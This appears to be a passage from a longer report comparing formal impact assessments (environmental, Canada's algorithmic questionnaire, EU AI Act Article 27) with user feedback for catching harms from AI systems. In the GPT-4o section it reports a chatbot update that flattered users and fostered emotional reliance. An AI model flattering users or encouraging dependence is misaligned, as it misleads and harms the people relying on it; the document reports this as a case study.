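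Suppose a company wants to open a quarry near a village. The planning authority begins with screening, to decide whether the quarry could do enough damage to need a full assessment. If so, the company and the authority agree on the scope: which effects to study, such as noise, dust, lorry traffic and groundwater, over what area and for how long. Specialists then measure present conditions, called the baseline, and predict how the quarry would change them, for example by raising noise at the nearest house from 42 to 50 decibels. They should also consider alternatives, such as another site.

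Consultation lets the villagers correct the forecast. A farmer might mention an unmapped well that supplies three houses. The company then proposes mitigation, such as an earth bank to block the noise, and the authority decides whether to allow the quarry and on what conditions. Once the quarry is working, follow-up means measuring the noise and comparing it with the forecast of 50 decibels.

If the scope of an assessment leaves out an effect, nobody forecasts it, mitigates it or follows it up. Follow-up is the only step that can reveal the omission, but organisations tend to neglect it. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, describes a lack of follow-up as a common complaint in the field. Glasson's *Follow-up* reviews the barriers to it and uses two British energy projects to show that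 it can expose important gaps between forecasts and results.

### Canada's questionnaire

Since April 2019, Canada's federal government has had to assess any automated system it uses to make or support an administrative decision about a person, such as whether to grant a visa. Officials have revised the assessment's questions and scoring several times, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

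A department that wants an algorithmic system fills in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (updated in May 2026). Its 65 questions about risk cover six areas.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
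| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to reduce the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, places the system in Level I (up to 25%), Level II (26% to 50%), Level III (51% to 75%) or Level IV (76% or more).

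Suppose a department plans to automate decisions on disability benefits and scores 90 of 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts the system in Level III. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80%, its risk score is reduced by 15% to 76.5, or 45% of the total, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay in Level III.

The level determines what the department must do. The main differences, in the version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that applied in April 2024, were these:

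| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice to the public | None | A notice in plain language | A notice and a published description of the system | The same as Level III |
| Who decides | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
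| Special approval | None | None | The head of the department | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

In the example, one mitigation point therefore determines whether a person has to make the final decision on each claim. Any system of levels has borderline cases, but this one depends on untested promises. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could earn the whole deduction without scoring any points for consultation.

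At every level, departments must test their data for bias, monitor the system's results and tell people how to challenge a decision. They complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, then publish the final version. They review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The revised directive also requires the responsible official to approve the assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

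A department that doesn't know the answer to a question on the questionnaire must choose the option with the lowest score. One that has never found out how long the effects of a wrong refusal last could therefore get a lower risk score than one that knows they last for years. The Secretariat concedes that risks are "difficult to fully anticipate" during development and relies on later reviews to catch what the first assessment missed. But the lower score may already have exempted the department from having to get an expert review or use a human decision-maker.

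Published assessments can also give readers very little information. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) compared the assessment for a system that sorts temporary visa applications with Reddit posts on the subject. Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, so it contains little about how officials use the system, what constrains them or whom it affects. Applicants would need this kind of detail to recognise a problem and report it.

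### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a similar exercise from some organisations that use high-risk AI. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Recital 96 of the Act, which explains the rule, gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services.

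The bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans would have to do such an assessment. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the bank would describe how the algorithm fits into its lending, how long and how often it intends to use the algorithm, and which groups of people are likely to be affected. It would also describe the specific harms those groups might suffer, how staff will oversee the algorithm, and what the bank will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain. The bank would send the results to the national authority, but Article 27 does not require it to publish them or wait for approval. The bank must update the assessment if it considers that any of this information has changed.

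None of this is compulsory yet, because the European Union postponed the duty, along with its other rules for uses such as credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The law that postponed the duty also lets organisations reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessments they already carry out.

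Critics object to the rule's content as well as its delay. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from a Spanish consumer federation, says the rule covers too few organisations and contains too few procedural safeguards. Recital 96 suggests involving the people affected, but Article 27 doesn't require it. The EU's AI Office must supply a template, but *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint from before the postponement, noted that none existed. Organisations that want to start early can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the civil society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote mainly for public authorities.

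The housing association may well count as a provider of public services, but a chatbot that only answers questions about rent is probably not a high-risk system. Article 27 also does not cover someone who talks to ChatGPT at home.

### How well assessments predict

The only substantial evidence on the accuracy of impact assessments comes from environmental assessment, where auditors have compared the outcomes of finished projects with the forecasts.

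The first national audit of this kind, in Australia in 1991, used only important, numerical and testable predictions. Their average accuracy, measured by how close the predicted figures were to the actual ones, was 44%. Accuracy averaged only 33% where the damage was worse than forecast, which is when people most needed a warning, compared with 53% where it was as forecast or milder.

British results look better. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. The auditors could check 488 predictions and judged 383 (79%) accurate or nearly accurate. They could not check the other 377, mostly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the effect depended on time. The predictions confirmed as accurate or nearly accurate therefore made up 44% of the total. The Australian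 figure is also 44%, but the two percentages measure different things.

How accurate formal impact assessments appear depends on how precise a prediction has to be. A 1987 American audit of 239 forecasts in 29 environmental impact statements found few that were plainly wrong. But only 30% were clearly close to the outcome, and almost as many passed mainly because they were vague. A forecast that a quarry will cause "some increase in noise" is almost certain to come true, but it does little to help a villager decide whether to object.

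These audits suggest that assessors usually name the right kinds of effect. The British auditors found only six impacts that nobody had predicted, and the American audit also found very few. EIANZ likewise reports that assessors rarely miss an impact completely but often get its size wrong. This is the best evidence for formal assessment, though auditors can count an unpredicted impact only if someone has noticed it. Engineers have also known for decades how quarries and roads do damage, so the audits provide much less evidence about products whose harms depend on how people respond to them.

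Forecasts of benefits can be wrong too, which matters when officials weigh those benefits against the damage. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) audited three coal mines in endangered caribou habitat in British Columbia, which the authorities had approved partly because of their forecast economic benefits. The mines provided 59% of the forecast jobs and 34% of the forecast corporate tax revenue. Three mines are a small sample, but the errors all favoured the company proposing the mine.

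Formal impact assessment is weak partly because of how assessors reach their conclusions. *Scientific shortcomings environmental impact statements internationally* compared reports from several countries and found that assessors overwhelmingly relied on professional judgement to decide whether an impact was significant, and explained little of their reasoning. The reports often described mitigation measures as effective without showing why, and few seriously considered how impacts might combine.

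No comparable test of accuracy seems to exist for AI impact assessments. *Is This Not Enough?* examined what one completed assessment contains, but did not check whether its forecasts came true. The EU's assessments are not yet compulsory, so no official set exists to audit. Canada has published assessments for years, but a score of 53% is not a prediction that events can confirm or refute. An auditor would need a prediction such as "the system will wrongly refuse no more than 4% of claims", and a later count of wrong refusals to compare with it.

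### Systems that adapt to their users

Matias and Wright (2022) doubt that better forecasting would be enough. In *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, they argue that nobody can yet reliably predict the effects of algorithms that both respond to people's behaviour and influence it.

Chicago's Strategic Subjects List ranked people for police attention. Each patrol gave the software new information about whom officers had met, and the software moved people with more police contact up the list. Officers who followed the list then gave those people still more attention. A test on the previous year's records could have missed this effect, because the police were not yet following the list when those records were made. The city ended the programme in 2020 after years of lawsuits, critical research and public pressure.

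The effects of remedies are also hard to predict because people adapt to them. In 2012, Instagram restricted searches for content that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. The people promoting it adapted, and their content became more popular. An assessor who recommended that restriction would have seemed responsible but made the problem worse. Matias and Wright conclude that assessments can do more harm than good without better general knowledge of feedback between people and algorithms and monitoring to spot problems as they occur.

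The argument applies only partly to chatbots. Matias and Wright mainly discuss algorithms that change without further work by engineers. ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats is one example, since it changes how the chatbot responds to each user. Training on thumbs-up ratings is slower, and engineers decide when to retrain the model and can test it before release. They have more opportunities to intervene than the Chicago police had, but a forecast about one version of the model may still be out of date a few months later.

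An organisation can prepare for a harm without predicting when or how it will happen. Andrews distinguishes prediction, which picks out the most likely future, from foresight, which helps people prepare for several plausible ones. For example, regulators can't predict which trade will start the next stock market crash like the one in 2010, when trading algorithms and human investors reacted to one another's sales so fast that investors lost billions of dollars within minutes. They therefore use "circuit breakers", rules that limit or halt trading when prices move too violently. An impact assessment could set a similar limit for an AI system and name the person who has to act when the system reaches it.

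When a company agrees in advance to take responsibility for certain outcomes, it also gives up the defence that they were unpredictable. Matias and Wright describe how Facebook's Nick Clegg used a defence of this kind, arguing that the company bears less responsibility for its algorithms because they respond to unpredictable people.

This reply is convincing for harms that someone can measure quickly, as exchanges can track prices to the second. There is no similarly quick way to detect that a million people are slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot. A limit on one harm also doesn't protect people from another that the assessors never considered.

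### The two methods side by side

| | Impact assessment | User feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before approval or release, and at later reviews | During a trial or after release |
| Cost of change | Usually low, because the design is still on paper | Low for software that the maker can roll back, high once people depend on the product |
| Harms nobody anticipated | Missed, unless someone mentions them in consultation | Can be found if people notice them and suspect the product |
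| Rare harms | Assessors can name them but can seldom say how likely they are | Many people may suffer before the first report |
| Non-users | Covered if the scope includes them | Mostly silent unless someone invites them to report |
| Ease of manipulation | The organisation that wants the project often writes the forecast | Campaigns can inflate the reports, and the maker can hide them |
| Legal force | Compulsory for some projects, and sometimes a condition of approval | Mostly voluntary, and makers seldom have to act on it |
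| Expense | Specialists' time at the start, however safe the project proves to be | Cheap to collect, but someone has to keep reading it |

For rare harms, the choice between user feedback and formal assessment depends on whether anyone can repair the damage. Waiting for the first reports might be tolerable for a billing error, but not for a medical device that can kill, where even a speculative forecast is worth having.

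User feedback and formal impact assessments can be manipulated in different ways. A biased assessment can look complete, because its author decides what to leave out and readers may not know enough to object. False complaints are easier to produce than a biased assessment, but often easier to spot. An assessor could limit bias by letting an independent body choose the assessment's scope, though this would add to the cost.

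Andrews points out that reacting to harm is practical because it relies on evidence and is less likely to waste money on trivial worries. But someone has to be harmed before there is any evidence. Nobody seems to have compared the findings and costs of user feedback and formal impact assessment on the same products, so the table draws on how each method works and on its record in separate fields.

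### What OpenAI foresaw about GPT-4o

Emotional reliance on GPT-4o allows at least a rough comparison of user feedback with formal assessment on a single product. OpenAI's system card of August 2024 was a documented forecast of harms, with a section on emotional reliance. It was not a formal impact assessment, because no regulator required it and the company had released the model three months earlier.

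| What OpenAI wrote in August 2024 | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Some testers used language that suggested a bond, such as "This is our last day together" | In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of heightened attachment |
| Users might need less human company, which could help lonely people but damage healthy relationships | In the month-long study with MIT, the heaviest users had the worst social outcomes on average, though they may have been struggling already |
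| A human-like voice might make people trust the model too much | The complaints of April 2025 were about flattery, which works in text as well |
| Remembering details about users might make them dependent | OpenAI changed how ChatGPT used its memory in the April 2025 update |

OpenAI forecast emotional reliance well. It identified the main harm, a group that might benefit, and a feature that could make dependence worse. It also said it needed to study the effects over longer periods and among more varied users. But in that section it did not estimate how many people might be affected or set a threshold for changing the product. The section also did not cover flattery or delusions, so for those harms the first failure was not foreseeing them.

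Outsiders could have had a statistical warning by 29 October 2024, the date of PuLSE's alert. OpenAI says it was tracking emotional use around that time, but it has not published what it saw or when, so outsiders cannot tell whether it detected the growth late or detected it early and waited.

For emotional reliance, the weakest step seems to have been acting on the risk. In March 2025, OpenAI published the research it had promised. A month later, it released the flattering update despite its testers' unease. OpenAI apparently made that decision separately from the study. It didn't publish scores from a test for emotional reliance until October 2025, fourteen months after the system card.

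A few affectionate remarks from testers would not have justified withdrawing a popular product in August 2024. But OpenAI could have tested every update for emotional reliance and decided in advance what result would delay a launch. Such a test might not have caught the flattery in April 2025, but it would have given OpenAI data to support the testers' concerns.

### A harm for each method

Assessment is better than user feedback at finding harms that are visible in a system's design but not to the people affected. One example is the harm from the data engineer's routine step, which carried the make-up of each neighbourhood into a set of risk scores. Canada's questionnaire asks what personal information a system uses and how the algorithm treats protected characteristics. An assessor who followed up those questions could discover the step before the system refused anyone. A rejected applicant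 would see only the refusal, and in the simulated mortgage trial the statistical test needed hundreds of reports to detect this kind of harm.

The questions help only if the engineer mentions the step, and an engineer who considers it routine may not. An assessor should therefore ask to see where each input comes from instead of relying on a summary. Assessment also depends on somebody knowing which question to ask, and nobody knew what to ask about chlorofluorocarbons for their first forty years.

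User feedback is better than formal assessment at finding harms that arise from the details of everyday use. Before a hospital adopted an AI scribe, an assessor could easily have predicted that its notes might contain errors, which would have been correct but too general to be much use. Physicians' comments showed that the errors included vague instructions for gradually reducing a medicine. With that detail, the hospital knows what to check and the supplier knows what to fix. An assessor might have thought of that error, but only as one of hundreds of possibilities, with no evidence of which would matter.

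### Joining the two methods

An organisation can use the assessment to plan how it will handle feedback. This resembles what environmental assessors call adaptive management. The International Association for Impact Assessment's *Guidance for implementing the impact assessment follow up international best practice principles* defines adaptive management as deliberate, repeated examination based on systematic monitoring, and contrasts it with learning from whatever mistakes happen to turn up.

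Suppose a benefits office is about to automate its decisions. With invented figures, its assessment could end with a plan like this one:

| Part of the plan | What the office decides before launch |
|---|---|
| Harm to watch | Wrong refusals |
| Baseline | Staff wrongly refused 4% of claims before automation |
| Groups to compare | Four, including disabled people, who make 10% of claims |
| Threshold | Strong evidence that a group sends more than twice its share of the reports |
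| Immediate action | A person rechecks every refusal in that group |
| Who is responsible | A named director |
| What triggers a new assessment | A confirmed rise above 4%, or a serious harm that is not in the plan |

If disabled people filed half the reports, the betting test from the vaccine trial would cross its threshold after about 32 reports, with a 10% overall risk of a false alarm. The director would then order the rechecks without having to argue about whether 32 reports are enough.

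Disabled people might send more reports because their claims are more complicated and staff made more mistakes on those claims even before the system was introduced. The reports alone cannot show whether the system made things worse, but the rechecks could if the office had recorded a separate baseline for each group. Drug regulators investigating myocarditis had to reconstruct such a baseline afterwards.

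Consultation can also improve the threshold. Disabled claimants might tell the assessors that they rarely complain because they fear losing their remaining benefits. The office would then know that the group's share of reports understates its share of the harm, and could lower the threshold for that group or survey its members directly. Matias and Wright want affected communities to be equal partners in assessments, and learning about such underreporting is a practical reason to involve them.

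Some reports should prompt action without any statistics. If one claimant writes that a wrong refusal left her unable to buy insulin, the office should investigate that day. Its form also needs a space for people to describe problems in their own words, and someone has to read what they write. Otherwise the office would look only for the harms it had already listed and would lose the main advantage of feedback, which is that it can reveal harms nobody predicted.

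Existing rules support parts of such a plan. Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, organisations must describe their complaint mechanisms, but they decide whether anything has changed enough to need an update. Under Canada's guidance, monitoring can inform when reviews happen, but a rise in complaints does not automatically reopen an assessment. A complaint threshold set in advance would reduce that discretion in both systems.

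An organisation could still protect itself by choosing a threshold that complaints will never reach. Publishing the plan before launch would let outsiders object, and a regulator could reject an unreasonable threshold. Thresholds also need revision, because the first ones will be partly guesswork. To stop an organisation from quietly raising a threshold as complaints approach it, the regulator could require a published reason for each change and apply the old threshold until it has approved the new one.

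A new assessment may take months, so the office should recheck refusals or restrict the system in the meantime. The assessors should start with the reports that the original plan failed to explain and ask whether the first assessment left out the harm, underestimated it or relied on mitigation that did not work. The office could publish the answers beside the original forecast. If many organisations did this, researchers could at last measure how accurate AI assessments are.
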